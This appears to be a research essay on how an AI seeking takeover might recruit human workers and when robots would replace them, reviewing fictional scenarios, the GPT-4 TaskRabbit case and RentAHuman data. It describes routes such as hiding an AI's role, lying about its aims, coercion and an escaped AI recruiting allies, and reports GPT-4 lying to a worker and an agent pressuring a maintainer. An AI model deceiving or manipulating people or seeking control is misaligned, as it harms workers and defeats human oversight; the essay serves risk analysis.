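The simplest way for an AI to get people to work is to pay them. It would need money and someone willing to make a contract with it. Karnofsky suggests that human allies could sign on its behalf, or people might deal with it directly. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* describes a website where AI agents can already hire people for physical tasks.

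Paying people would fail if banks froze the AI's accounts, governments banned working for it, or too many workers refused. But high pay might persuade many workers to take orders through an earpiece. A worker who refused to build robots would lose her whole wage and barely delay the robots, so she might take the job even if she wished nobody would. A union or a legal ban could solve this problem by getting everyone to refuse.

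Workers might have little bargaining power. Davidson and Hadshar think wages for physical work could rise at this stage, though this is less clear if many former office workers want the same jobs. They also suggest pay might become more equal, because workers directed by AI would be more interchangeable.

An AI could direct a workforce without employing anyone if a company's managers followed its advice. The company would own the site, pay the wages and deal with the law, and the AI would need only the managers' trust. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) describes the "personless corporation" that the legal scholar Meir Dan-Cohen imagined in 1986, which replaced its workers with machines, handed its decisions to computers and bought back its own shares. A company run by an AI without robots would still need human workers, even though the AI made its decisions.

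Governments that followed an AI's advice could do more than companies that did, since governments can change the law and call on armies. Either would stop following the advice if it was visibly bad for the people receiving it, or if those people had an independent adviser they trusted more. Requiring a person to approve every decision would help only if that person sometimes said no.

An AI might hide its role if people would refuse to work for it. It would need a believable employer as a front, and it would have to keep workers from discovering the truth by sharing what they knew. This gets harder as the workforce grows. If each worker had an independent 1 per cent chance of finding out and telling the authorities, the chance of keeping the secret among 500 workers would be less than 1 per cent (0.99<sup>500</sup> ≈ 0.007).

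An AI could avoid much of this difficulty by lying only about its aims. Karnofsky mentions people who might build robots without knowing that AIs could later take control of them. These workers might know who employed them, and even that an AI was giving the instructions, but nothing they saw at work would reveal what the robots were for.

Karnofsky also considers sincere promises, in which AIs that expected to end up in charge might offer people better treatment afterwards in return for help now. Such an AI would need a real chance of winning and a way to make people believe its promise. Suppose an AI promises a worker a million dollars if it takes over. If she thinks it has a 20 per cent chance of succeeding and, if it does, a 25 per cent chance of keeping its word, the promise is worth only 50,000 dollars to her.

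The worker could not tell a sincere promise from a false one unless she could inspect the AI's goals. The AI could build some trust by keeping smaller promises first, but a dishonest AI could do that too. After a takeover no court could enforce the bargain, so she would be relying on the AI to keep its word when it no longer needed her.

An AI could coerce people only if it already had weapons, control over food or electricity, or a government willing to use force on its behalf. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast with Tom Davidson and William MacAskill, discusses why authoritarian states might have an advantage in rapid industrial growth. One plausible reason is that they can move workers and clear land without asking permission.

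An AI that relied on forced labour would be vulnerable to its workers, who could strike, damage machines or cut its power. Forced workers are also hard to use for jobs that take judgement, because a supervisor cannot easily tell a mistake from sabotage. However, workers would lose much of this protection if the AI made every decision and watched every movement, because it would then have less need of their goodwill. Even people who had joined freely for good pay could find it hard to leave once the AI controlled the supplies they lived on.

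### Human workers in three takeover scenarios

*AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story, gives AI-directed labour a larger role than most accounts of AI takeover do. In the version that ends badly, a misaligned system called Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to the US government. It still needs permission for major decisions, but officials almost always accept what it recommends. In 2028 the United States and China, afraid of each other's weapons, set up special economic zones where they waive most regulations and let AIs plan production.

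Workers who have lost their jobs to AI pour into the zones, attracted by huge salaries and shares in the companies. Agent-5 uses smartphones and augmented-reality glasses to instruct them in every detail of building the factories. By the end of the year the factories are producing a million robots a month. In 2029 people realise that they are obsolete. A few still sell things to the robot economy, such as old equipment for scrap, while the rest live on a luxurious basic income or keep up the appearance of doing their old jobs.

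Agent-5 does not need to force anyone to build its factories, because it combines high pay and official trust with deception about its aims. In the story, workers come for the salaries, and governments hurry because of the arms race. The story assumes that newcomers could build factories generations ahead of anything they know, without long delays while the AI learns from mistakes on site. It also assumes that neither government finds an adviser able to expose Agent-5.

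Karnofsky gives people a smaller part. In his essay, AIs that are no more capable than people recruit human allies to buy property and rent servers, which gives the AIs a base that others cannot easily shut down. People might then help to build robots, knowingly or not. He thinks that even if companies kept the number of AIs small, a single escaped AI could make a few copies of itself, recruit some allies and earn enough money for those allies to run many more copies.

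Karnofsky says he is assuming the AIs would work together against humanity, because he wants to show only that such an attack could succeed. *Some thoughts on AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined* objects that this also assumes smooth coordination among a vast number of systems. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* adds that he seems to leave out the messy geopolitics that would be likely. On human labour, the largest gap in his account is how the AIs would get from owning a site to filling it with military equipment. He lists ways to get the site but does not estimate how many workers the equipment would take, or how long they would have before an army arrived.

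Of the three stories, only the one in Yudkowsky and Soares's book has the AI choose which workers to keep alive. SuperSummary's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a study guide to the book, recounts how an AI called Sable escapes from the company that made it and gets people to work for it, many of whom do not know what they are helping. It then causes a pandemic designed to let it choose whom to save, because it still needs workers to maintain its data centres. People depend on copies of Sable for treatment, and the shortage of workers ends all resistance to automation. As more people die, factories produce humanoid robots, and a shrinking human workforce helps to run the infrastructure until Sable becomes a superintelligence and no longer needs human workers.

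Yudkowsky and Soares offer the details as illustrations and predict only the ending. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out that Sable has abilities today's most powerful models lack, such as thinking as one mind across hundreds of thousands of processors. AI in Context left several of these abilities out of its video version to show that the danger might not depend on them. The story also requires industry to keep running through a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity within six months. Sable would have to know which workers were essential, keep them alive and replace the others in time.

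In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they chose an especially slow and comprehensible version of events. They could have skipped the stage in which Sable relies on people and made it a superintelligence almost at once. In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, they also suggest that a superintelligence might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory. If so, it might never need a large human workforce.

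Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people would only slow down a superintelligence that was building a power plant. That is plausible if the AI already has machines that can build almost anything, but an AI without them would need people for jobs such as pouring concrete. How long it would need human workers depends on whether a little laboratory work is enough to produce those machines.

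## AI systems that have hired or directed people so far

Sable and Agent-5 are fictional, but AI systems have already hired real people, mostly for short, rather odd jobs. Headlines tend to credit the AI with everything, even when a person made most of the decisions. Four questions help separate the AI's role from people's: who chose the goal, who chose to use a person, who paid, and whether the person did the work.

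If the composer tells an AI assistant to get her a bottle of whisky and it hires a courier with her bank card, she has chosen the goal and paid, while the assistant has chosen to use a person. If the courier never turns up, the case shows only that an AI can advertise a job. The case would resemble the recruitment in the takeover stories only if the AI had chosen the goal, paid with money it controlled, and got the work done.

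### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

The best-known case dates from early 2023, before OpenAI released GPT-4. OpenAI had asked the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, to test whether the model could make money and copy itself. One exercise involved a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, an online market for odd jobs, and asked for help with the puzzle.

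The worker asked, apparently as a joke, whether GPT-4 was a robot. The testers had told the model to write out its reasoning, and it wrote that it should not reveal this and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker supplied the solution.

GPT-4 could not browse the web, so a researcher operated the TaskRabbit website for it. The testers also came up with the idea of using TaskRabbit, set the goal and provided the money. GPT-4 wrote the messages, including the lie. The exercise is good evidence that a 2023 model could deceive a worker in a short chat, but poor evidence that it could have found and hired one by itself.

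### How an agent hires through RentAHuman

Newer AI agents are language models connected to software that lets them act without a researcher clicking for them. In February 2026 the software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his cofounder Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman, a website where such agents can hire people. Liteplo claimed that it had 10,000 users within 48 hours, according to The Decoder, which said the site was probably a gimmick. One early listing offered $100 to anyone who would stand in a crowded place with a sign saying an AI had paid them to hold it.

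An agent connects to the site through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to give language models access to outside tools, or through another programming interface. A user setting up RentAHuman's connector can let the agent register its own account or link it to a human operator. The agent can then search profiles by skill, place and hourly rate, and message people. It can also post a task with a budget and a description of the required proof, wait for applications, and accept an applicant.

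The agent pays into escrow, where a third party holds the money until the job is done. API Evangelist's *Rentahuman*, a directory entry for software developers, lists payment by card or in a digital currency tied to the dollar. The worker then sends proof, such as a photograph, and the client checks it and releases the money.

A person can take over any of these steps. RentAHuman's website invites clients to choose a worker themselves or "let your AI agent make the match". Parolari (2026), in *La inteligencia artificial llevaba años amenazando con quitarnos el trabajo*, points out that the site's documentation also provides for a person to supervise an agent and approve its payments. A listing might therefore come from an agent that decided almost everything, or from a person who typed it in by hand. An agent that has earned no money can spend only what a person has given it.

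### Many workers and few agents

The number of people offering to work rose quickly. Teletica's *Nuevo sitio web permite a la IA alquilar trabajadores humanos* (2026) gave the site's own figure as about 392,000 on 11 February. Within two weeks of its launch, the site reported 539,000 registered workers, and it later claimed more than 787,000 profiles. These figures don't show how many people actually worked. Teletica adds that only a fraction of the early users had connected the digital wallet they then needed to get paid, and that a 40-dollar job collecting a package in San Francisco went undone for days.

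Far fewer agents were hiring. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 listings that the site showed publicly on 20 February. Judging by account identifiers, which show how each account connects, 204 listings came through the ordinary website, 52 through the interface for programs and 47 through MCP. The last two groups, 99 listings or 32.7 per cent, were posted by software and came from only 28 accounts, about one for every 19,000 registered workers.

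This method can err in both directions, because a person can use a program to post a listing and an AI can operate the ordinary website through a browser. Some of the 99 do look automatic. One account posted 20 listings with a median gap of 28 seconds. Another system posted seven listings asking people to phone an organisation, in one case to confirm its opening hours, and send the answer to a web address where software would collect it. That is strong evidence of automation, but a program with no AI in it could do the same.

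Very little hiring followed. The 303 listings offered 12,049 places, because one listing can ask for hundreds of people. The site's homepage labelled the number of places "total bounties", which may explain why Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* reported more than 11,000 job ads that month.

Mehta and Deshkumar write that 97.4 per cent of listings were filled or partly filled, but they seem to have divided 295 filled places by 303 listings. The 295 filled places are 2.4 per cent of the 12,049 places, and their breakdown by type of account gives 0.8 per cent. Even if people did all 295 jobs and each took two hours, the total would be 590 hours, or about 15 weeks' work for one full-time employee.

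Mehta and Deshkumar were mainly looking for misuse. Two coders read every listing separately, sorted the suspicious ones into six types and settled their disagreements by discussion. The reported agreement on which listings were suspicious was 0.86, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is slightly too high, since the coders' 24 disagreements allow at most about 0.84, but agreement was still good. Some clients wanted help with fraud or impersonation, both through the website and through the interfaces that programs use. Seven simple text filters would have caught 51 suspicious listings with one false alarm, so the site could easily have blocked the crudest of these jobs.

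A larger study used a different measure and found a smaller share of agents. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, collected listings on 31 May and removed those that did not ask anyone to do anything, such as advertisements. Of the 779 tasks left, 676 (87 per cent) were labelled "human", 72 had a label naming an agent or bot, and 31 were labelled "other". The 72 came from 20 displayed names, and one name accounted for half of those tasks.

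The drop from 33 to 9 per cent does not show that agents were using the site less, because users or the site assign these labels and nobody outside can verify them. In February the site had labelled 300 of the 303 listings "human", including all 99 that software had posted. If the labels were still that unreliable in May, 9 per cent could be much too low. But Liteplo says in *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) that "most listings are posted by humans who run or use agents".

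Agents had not simply moved to other sites either. YeckehZaare also searched two rivals, and found one listing on Human Pages and none on GoHireHumans. In August, Human Pages had no open listings and GoHireHumans had four. In October, Parolari compared YeckehZaare's figures with the more than 750,000 profiles that RentAHuman then displayed, and concluded that making it possible for agents to hire people is far from showing that it works on a large scale.

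### What agents ask for and whether they pay

About half of YeckehZaare's 779 tasks (48.5 per cent) required somebody to act in the physical world. The share was 75 per cent among listings labelled agent or bot and 45 per cent among those labelled human. This difference would fit with agents hiring people mostly because agents have no bodies, but the evidence is tentative. The 72 agent or bot listings came from so few clients that a handful of projects could produce the difference, and 30 of the listings were for field research.

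An AI without a body also needs a way to check the work it hires people to do. Requests for photographs appeared in 57 per cent of listings labelled as coming from agents or bots, compared with 35 per cent of other listings. A photograph can confirm a simple errand, such as holding up a sign, but it can't show whether the bolts inside a water pump are tight. An AI that hired people to build a factory would need measurements, tests or other workers as inspectors.

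Workers, in turn, have to trust the client to pay them. The reporter in Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) earned nothing from two days on the site. One of the two researchers behind the February study applied for a job following an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot, but the client never accepted the application or paid. The study also found that 35 of the 37 listings marked "completed" had no filled places, and interprets this as a sign that clients often get work for nothing. Clients could also have closed listings on which nobody had done any work. In October, Parolari reported that some users still had trouble getting paid.

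Unpaid workers would be a serious problem for an AI that wanted a lasting workforce. Someone who has lost two hours' pay will probably not come back, and may warn others. This is technically easy to fix, since escrow can release payment automatically when the work passes a test, but the client has to value its reputation more than free labour.

### Who made the decisions in five jobs

Individual jobs show more clearly what the AI itself decided. Pérez Colomé describes two from RentAHuman. In Budapest, someone earned 70 dollars for standing in a square for two hours with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job". The client was Peter Weiler, a Hungarian artist who wanted to try out the site. In Porto, someone earned 9 euros for walking in slow circles in front of the city hall for ten minutes and recording a video, with no reason given in the listing.

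Another listing, posted in February under the name Clawdia, asked for someone to bring a cold Pepsi to the door of a club in Barcelona at exactly 19:30. Mehta and Deshkumar see no sign that a person reviewed the request. But *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) quotes a longer version that begins "My human David needs someone to meet him", which suggests that David at least knew about it. Semafor reports that an agent helping to run a convention noticed the beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more.

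The fifth job comes from *Towards a happy future with AI employers*, not from a news report about RentAHuman. It is an account by the owners of Bengt, an office AI they had equipped with a phone and a camera. Bengt hired a man named Vadim to assemble a gym and paid him ten times the minimum wage. When the owners phoned Vadim afterwards, he said he had already realised his employer was an AI because it had sounded like a bot on the phone. He thought this was funny and had no complaints, since the booking was easy and the payment was fast.

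| Job | Who chose the goal? | Who chose to use a person? | Who paid? | Did a person do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign in Budapest | Weiler | Weiler | Weiler | Yes |
| Walk in Porto | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |
| Pepsi in Barcelona | Apparently David | Unclear | Unclear | Unknown |
| Beer for a convention | People chose the event; the agent chose to restock | The agent | The agent, probably with the organisers' money | Apparently |
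| Gym in an office | Probably the owners | Probably the agent | The agent, probably with the owners' money | Yes |

The beer and gym cases are the most informative. In both, an AI seems to have handled the hiring, and a stranger did something useful that the AI could not do. The beer case also shows how an agent can choose small goals of its own while serving a larger one people gave it. The Budapest job attracted more attention but is less informative, because Weiler could have arranged it without an AI by putting up an ordinary advertisement.

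### AI systems as managers

Running a business with human staff is much harder than arranging a delivery, because a manager has to plan shifts, notice when somebody is struggling, deal with quarrels and keep people from leaving. *RentAHuman*, a profile of the company on the website of its investor, Y Combinator, mentions an experiment in which an AI managed a laundromat, but gives no results. It does not report how many people worked there, how long they stayed or whether the business made money, so it shows little more than that somebody has tried this.

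*Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) found that people working under an AI accepted less money without losing motivation, though it describes the findings of earlier experiments as mixed. If the result holds in ordinary workplaces, an AI could run a workforce more cheaply than a human manager could. It might also meet less resistance when it treated people badly, because they would take low pay from a machine less personally than low pay from a human boss. But volunteers in an experiment can leave easily and have no reason to suspect the manager's wider aims, so the result doesn't show how people would react to an AI that controlled their livelihood.

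### Influence over people who have not applied

Everyone who applies for a job on RentAHuman is already willing to work for an AI. To recruit more widely, an AI would have to persuade people who were not looking for such work. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money.

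The donations matter more than the debates because they show that AI persuasion can change what people do as well as what they say they believe. But donating is very different from working. A donor decides once, in minutes, and usually for a cause she thinks is good, while a worker on a building site has to decide every morning for months whether to keep going, with time to talk it over with friends who think she should quit.

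In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute described an AI agent that tried to get somebody to act without hiring them. The agent pressured a software maintainer, who refused, so the attempt failed on the last of the four questions.

One refusal was enough in that case because an outsider cannot simply replace a project's maintainer. For a simple errand, the agent could ask someone else. The February listings on RentAHuman attracted a median of 29 applications. If each of 29 applicants independently had a 90 per cent chance of refusing a job after seeing the details, the chance that at least one accepted would still be about 95 per cent (1 − 0.9<sup>29</sup> ≈ 0.95). Refusal is therefore a much better safeguard when only a few people have the skills or access a job requires than when almost anyone can do it.

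### From single errands to a workforce

An AI can already find a stranger, explain a simple physical task, check a photograph of the result and pay. The gym shows that this can work with little human help, and it doesn't require a superintelligence. Unlike bringing David a Pepsi, building a factory would take thousands of people whose jobs depend on one another. If the electricians are late, the plasterers, painters and machine fitters all have to wait.

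The technical arrangements for hiring on that scale are also incomplete. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) reviewed research and technical standards published up to the end of August 2026 and found no general protocol for recruiting, paying and checking human workers across institutions. Existing standards let an agent pause and ask a person for information or approval. RentAHuman handles recruitment and payment, but only on its own site.

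This would slow down an AI that had to hire everyone itself, but it would matter less for one that worked through an existing company. Today's agents mostly do what their users ask, and few users need to hire a stranger, so the small number of agents on RentAHuman does not show that large-scale hiring would fail. An AI with a large budget and a factory to build would have far more reason to hire. Nobody has tried this yet, so the evidence on whether hiring at that scale would work is weak either way.

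The jobs also provide almost no evidence about workers' loyalty. Vadim had no complaints about an employer that paid ten times the minimum wage for harmless work. He might have felt differently if his neighbours had called him a traitor, or if a rival had offered him twice as much to leave the gym half built. No known job on RentAHuman put a worker in that position, and most ended before the worker had time to reconsider.

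Both workers whose reactions we know about suspected that they were dealing with a machine. GPT-4 overcame the suspicion by lying, at a time when few people expected a program to hire them, but Bengt did not fool Vadim at all. Better voices will make an AI harder to recognise, but it is harder for an AI to hide what it is from a large workforce than from one person.

The Porto job comes closest to Karnofsky's case of people who do not know what their work is for, since someone walked in circles for 9 euros without being told why. But the job took only ten minutes in a public square, so it is weak evidence about whether hundreds of people constructing a building would show as little curiosity.

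## Whether people or robots would be cheaper for an AI

An AI that could hire thousands of people would still have reason to build robots if an hour of robot work cost less than an hour's wages. A robot draws no pay, but somebody has to build it, power it and repair it, and eventually it wears out. Its cost for each hour of human work it replaces is

c = (P/L + R + E) / h,

where P is the robot's price and L is its working life in hours. R and E are the cost of repairs and electricity for each hour it runs. The last term, h, is how many hours of human work it does in that time, so h is 1 if the robot keeps up with a person and 0.5 if it is half as fast.

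Binder (2026), a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, gives an example in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that favours the robot. A 30,000-dollar robot runs day and night and replaces a person who costs 30 dollars an hour, so it pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Binder leaves out repairs and electricity. He assumes elsewhere that a humanoid robot draws about a kilowatt, so electricity would add only about 10 cents an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

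How long the robot lasts matters far more. If the same 30,000-dollar robot lasts only a week, or 168 hours, it costs about 179 dollars an hour, which is six times the wage. In that week it does 5,040 dollars' worth of work. The table gives the hourly cost for different working lives, again without repairs or electricity.

| Working life, running day and night | 30,000-dollar robot | 50,000-dollar robot |
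|---|---|---|
| One week | $179 | $298 |
| Six weeks | $30 | $50 |
| One year | $3.42 | $5.71 |
| Five years | $0.68 | $1.14 |

A robot that breaks down every week may be repairable, so its hourly cost depends on the price of repairs as well as on how long the whole machine lasts. Suppose its frame lasts three years but one of its motors fails every week, and a new motor costs 1,000 dollars including fitting. The robot then costs about 7 dollars an hour, still well below the wage.

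The robot also has to be busy. If a job at a remote pumping station takes two hours a week, a 30,000-dollar robot that does nothing else for five years works only 520 hours, at about 58 dollars an hour. A robot also takes longer to pay for itself where wages are low. Where people earn 3 dollars an hour, the same robot must run for 10,000 hours, or nearly 14 months nonstop, to save its purchase price in wages.

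The formula also leaves out the cost of the computing that controls the robot. Binder's longer series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, uses an estimate by Carlsmith that 10<sup>15</sup> calculations a second would match a human brain. Renting a server that can do 30 times as many costs about 20 dollars an hour, so controlling one robot would cost about 67 cents an hour. But Carlsmith's plausible range covers four orders of magnitude. If the true figure were a hundred times the central estimate, control alone would cost 67 dollars an hour, and people would be cheaper however long the robot lasted.

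The other is installation. In *The people building humanoid robots say the hype is running ahead*, Jacobs quotes Ani Kelkar, a McKinsey partner, as saying that only about 20 of every 100 dollars spent on deploying robots pays for the machine. The rest pays for systems that protect people from it. At that ratio, a 30,000-dollar robot needs another 120,000 dollars of spending, or 2.74 dollars an hour over five years. Humanoid robots may need less protection around them because they are lighter than industrial machines, and an AI running a factory with no people inside could leave out most of the protection.

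### Better software and worn-out joints

Cotra and Lee disagree about what keeps robots from replacing people. Lee's most useful example is Starship's delivery robot, a very simple box on wheels that carries lunch along pavements at four miles an hour. It already seemed to work well when he saw it six years earlier, and he expected such robots to be everywhere soon. The company has grown a great deal since then, but the robots are still not everywhere. Lee is unsure why, but he suspects that making them reliable and easy to repair took a lot of engineering, and that people still had to maintain them in a business with thin profits.

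Humanoid robots are harder to build, and Lee doubts that their hands, balance and sense of touch are close to a person's. He compares the problem to flight, where engineers can build aeroplanes that outdo birds in some respects, but nobody knows how to build a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and lands on a branch. People may likewise keep a lasting advantage over robots at some tasks.

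Cotra thinks the main limit on robots is control software, as she believes it was for self-driving cars. If she is right, a sufficiently capable AI could get useful work out of robots that already exist. The best evidence for this is Binder's examples of clumsy tools that do skilled work because a person controls them. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and surgeons have operated with them. Amputees farm and weld with a split hook that has two rigid fingers and no sense of touch.

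*Why humanoid robots won't catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026), from Lee's newsletter Understanding AI, discusses the Tesla robots that served drinks at a party in 2024, apparently under the remote control of human operators. It concludes that the hardware was good enough for a bartender but the software was not. Another reason it gives for pessimism is that the most impressive demonstrations involve tasks that take a person a few minutes, while rebuilding an engine takes hours and requires the robot to keep track of what it has already done.

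Robot hands have also improved. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* reports that the best ones now match or exceed the dexterity of human hands. It adds that OpenAI's Astra, a language model not designed for physical work, can teach itself to paint a picture when connected to a robotic arm. City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share* (2026) reports that AgiBot, a Chinese manufacturer, has announced a hand that can sense touch over its whole surface. This is the company's own description of its product, but it suggests that Lee's objection about touch may not last as long as he expects.

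Better control helps less with wear. A person operating a robotic arm for an afternoon shows that the arm can do the job, but not that it will still work after two years in a dusty factory or a greasy kitchen. Life.ru's *Дорогие и недостаточно надёжные* reports that one American manufacturer, Reflex Robotics, wants its joints to survive 20 million bends. A joint that bent once a second would reach that number in about 231 days of continuous work. A 30,000-dollar robot that lasted that long would cost 5.40 dollars an hour, which is less than most wages in rich countries, but the 20 million bends are still only a target. A superintelligence might design a tougher joint in an afternoon, but somebody would then have to make it and test it under load.

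An AI could also change the work to suit robots. Binder points out that factories demand dexterity because engineers designed them for people with hands. A robot doesn't have to grip a drill and pull its trigger if the drill is part of its arm. Lee accepts some of this, and says that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if machines had bigger knobs. Lian Jye Su, an analyst quoted in TechTarget's *Humanoid robots not quite ready for primetime*, warns that reorganising work around robots would be expensive for most businesses. That cost is serious in an old factory but much smaller in a new one that an AI designs for robots. Redesign helps least with things already in the ground, such as cable tunnels and water mains.

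Lee also objects that humanoid robots have to compete with simpler machines that need only a little human help. He expects these cheaper, more durable machines to take over 95 to 99 per cent of a job and leave the rest to people. If a machine costs 2 dollars an hour and does 95 per cent of the work, and a person paid 30 dollars an hour does the rest, the average cost of an hour's work is 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 30 = 3.40 dollars. Replacing the person with a second 2-dollar machine would save only 1.40 dollars an hour, so an AI concerned only with cost could leave the person there for years.

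### The robots that exist now

Production of humanoid robots is growing very quickly. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) puts shipments in the first half of 2026 at more than 22,000, nearly four times as many as a year before. Manufacturers shipped more than 16,000 in the third quarter, bringing the nine-month total above 38,000, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026).

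WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) gives a rival research firm's lower estimate of about 19,100 robots for the first half of the year. The two firms differ much more about what the robots are for. Counterpoint puts entertainment, research and training-data collection at over 60 per cent of shipments, manufacturing at 13 per cent and warehouses at 5 per cent. Its rival puts industrial and commercial uses at more than 70 per cent. They may define commercial use differently, since a robot that greets customers in a shop could count as either service or entertainment. Counterpoint's figures imply that only about 4,000 of the robots shipped in those six months went to factories and warehouses, and a Counterpoint director quoted by IT之家 says such uses are still at the trial stage.

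The price of humanoid robots has fallen steeply. Hindustan Times reports that a laboratory paid about a million dollars for one in the mid-2000s, and that a Chinese equivalent now costs about 50,000. The average price of a humanoid from Unitree, one of the largest manufacturers, fell by 72 per cent between 2023 and 2025, to 166,400 yuan, or roughly 23,000 dollars. Unitree sells a child-sized model for around 13,500 dollars, and Tesla reportedly hopes to sell its full-sized Optimus for 20,000. AgiBot's revenue for the first half of 2026 was about 30,000 dollars per robot shipped, though some of that money may have come from other products. Binder's price is therefore realistic for a robot that somebody can buy now, but that robot may not be able to replace a worker around the clock.

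Few companies publish figures that would settle whether people or robots are cheaper. The best recent figures come from the electronics and car company Xiaomi, which has tested a humanoid robot at feeding special nuts into a car production line. Chip.pl's *Robot awansował z praktykanta. Tylko jeden punkt dzieli robota Xiaomi od człowieka* (2026) reports that the robot's success rate rose from 90.2 per cent in March to 98 per cent in July, compared with about 99 per cent for people. On two newer tasks, sorting flexible panels and folding empty containers, the robot's success rate was 90 per cent.

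How much that last percentage point matters depends on what a failure costs. At March's pace of one attempt every 76 seconds, the robot makes about 47 attempts an hour. It fails roughly once an hour at a 98 per cent success rate and once every two hours at 99 per cent. If a person on 30 dollars an hour takes five minutes to fix each failure, the robot's extra failures add about 1.20 dollars an hour. But if each failure stops the line and loses 500 dollars of output, they add about 237 dollars an hour, and the AI should hire a person. Xiaomi has not disclosed how often the robot needs servicing, so outsiders cannot work out its full hourly cost.

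Engineers who plan to use robots in large numbers have the same concern. In 머니투데이's *로봇 춤 넘어 진짜 '공장 직원' 됐다…현장서 본 패러다임 대전환* (2026), an Amazon robotics manager says that a 90 per cent success rate is meaningless for anyone deploying hundreds of robots, who would need more than 99 per cent. In a warehouse that ships a million items a day, he says, a one-in-a-million error happens every day. But 머니투데이's *연구실 나와 돈 벌 시간"… 로봇, 산업화 열쇠는 '대량생산'* (2026) reports that Agility Robotics' humanoid Digit now works full shifts in a clothing company's warehouse. In the same article, a manager at the parts supplier Schaeffler says that the industry cannot produce robots by the hundred thousand until it standardises its gears and motors.

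There are far fewer humanoid robots than people. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives the total for that year, and installations in the first nine months of 2026 bring it to about 54,000, plus a few from earlier years. If none of these robots had broken, and each worked day and night and so replaced four full-time workers, together they would do the work of about 216,000 people. Even if only a quarter of the world's eight billion people could do useful physical work, there would be more than 9,000 of them for each worker the robots replaced.

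Industry forecasts do not show that gap closing soon. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts that annual shipments will grow by nearly 95 per cent a year and pass 510,000 by 2030, which would bring the total ever shipped to about a million. Lee thinks a robot workforce able to replace people would need 100 million to a billion machines, and expects building it to take 10 to 20 years after somebody has a prototype as good as a human body. But the industry forecasts are for a market in which robots are still of limited use. An AI that could make them fully useful would give companies a reason to build far more.

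### How fast robots could multiply

Once robots can build robots, their number can grow without more human workers. The robot doubling time is how long robots and their factories would take to double the number of robots. It is much longer than the six weeks in which Binder's robot repays its price, because twice as many robots need twice as many factories, machine tools and power stations, and most of the effort goes into building those.

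Binder estimates the doubling time from tables in which the US government records what each industry buys from every other. The tables for 2017 cover 402 industries, and other tables record the buildings and equipment each industry uses. For example, suppose an economy has a single industry, whose factories are worth $100 billion and produce $150 billion worth of goods a year. Making those goods uses up $75 billion in materials, and replacing worn-out equipment takes another $15 billion. The remaining $60 billion can go into new factories, so the economy can grow by 60 per cent a year. If it reinvests continuously, it doubles in ln 2/0.6 years, or about 14 months.

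With hundreds of industries, the calculation has to find a mix of outputs that can all grow together:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx.

Here x lists each industry's yearly output, Ax is the materials the industries use up, and Dx is what replaces worn-out equipment. B records the buildings and machines needed for each unit of yearly output, so gBx is what the industries must add if everything grows at rate g. The fastest possible growth rate is the largest g for which the equation can hold with every industry producing something. Today's economy grows far more slowly because extra factories would have no workers. People therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce and use most of the rest to replace what wears out.

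In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, which uses 398 of the industries, output doubles every 1.2 years with 30,000-dollar robots and factories running their current hours. Running the factories around the clock, with pauses for maintenance, shortens this to about 11 months. Allowing for poorer ores, a switch away from fossil fuels and construction time brings it back to 1.2 years. Davidson and Hadshar also put the initial doubling time for robots at roughly a year.

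This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both estimates assume that machines can already do all the physical work. Binder also assumes that production methods stay as they were in 2017, which probably makes his estimated growth too slow, and that the economy reinvests all its output, which makes it too fast. He calculates that the economy would double every 20 months if half of its output went to people.

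He also writes that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not slow growth significantly, but his own tables suggest a larger effect. At current working hours, the doubling time rises from 1.2 years to 2.1 if robots cost ten times as much and need ten times the computing. The robot economy would not grow at all if robots lasted only a week, since each would use up far more than it produced.

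Chips could limit growth more than the average across industries suggests. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* argues that the most advanced chip factories are so complex and take so long to build that more money might not double their number every year. Binder replies that chips are a small part of the capital the economy needs, but admits that he has not studied the problem closely. An input that makes up a small share of spending can still limit the whole economy's growth if nothing can replace it.

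The first doubling would take longer than later ones, because today's economy makes a lot of consumer goods and not much machinery. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, energy output takes 4.3 years to double at current working hours and 2.4 years with factories running around the clock. Construction delays lengthen the 2.4 years to about four. Even so, the number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. The series compares this with an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that manufacturers could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand surged. That estimate is at least ten times IDC's forecast.

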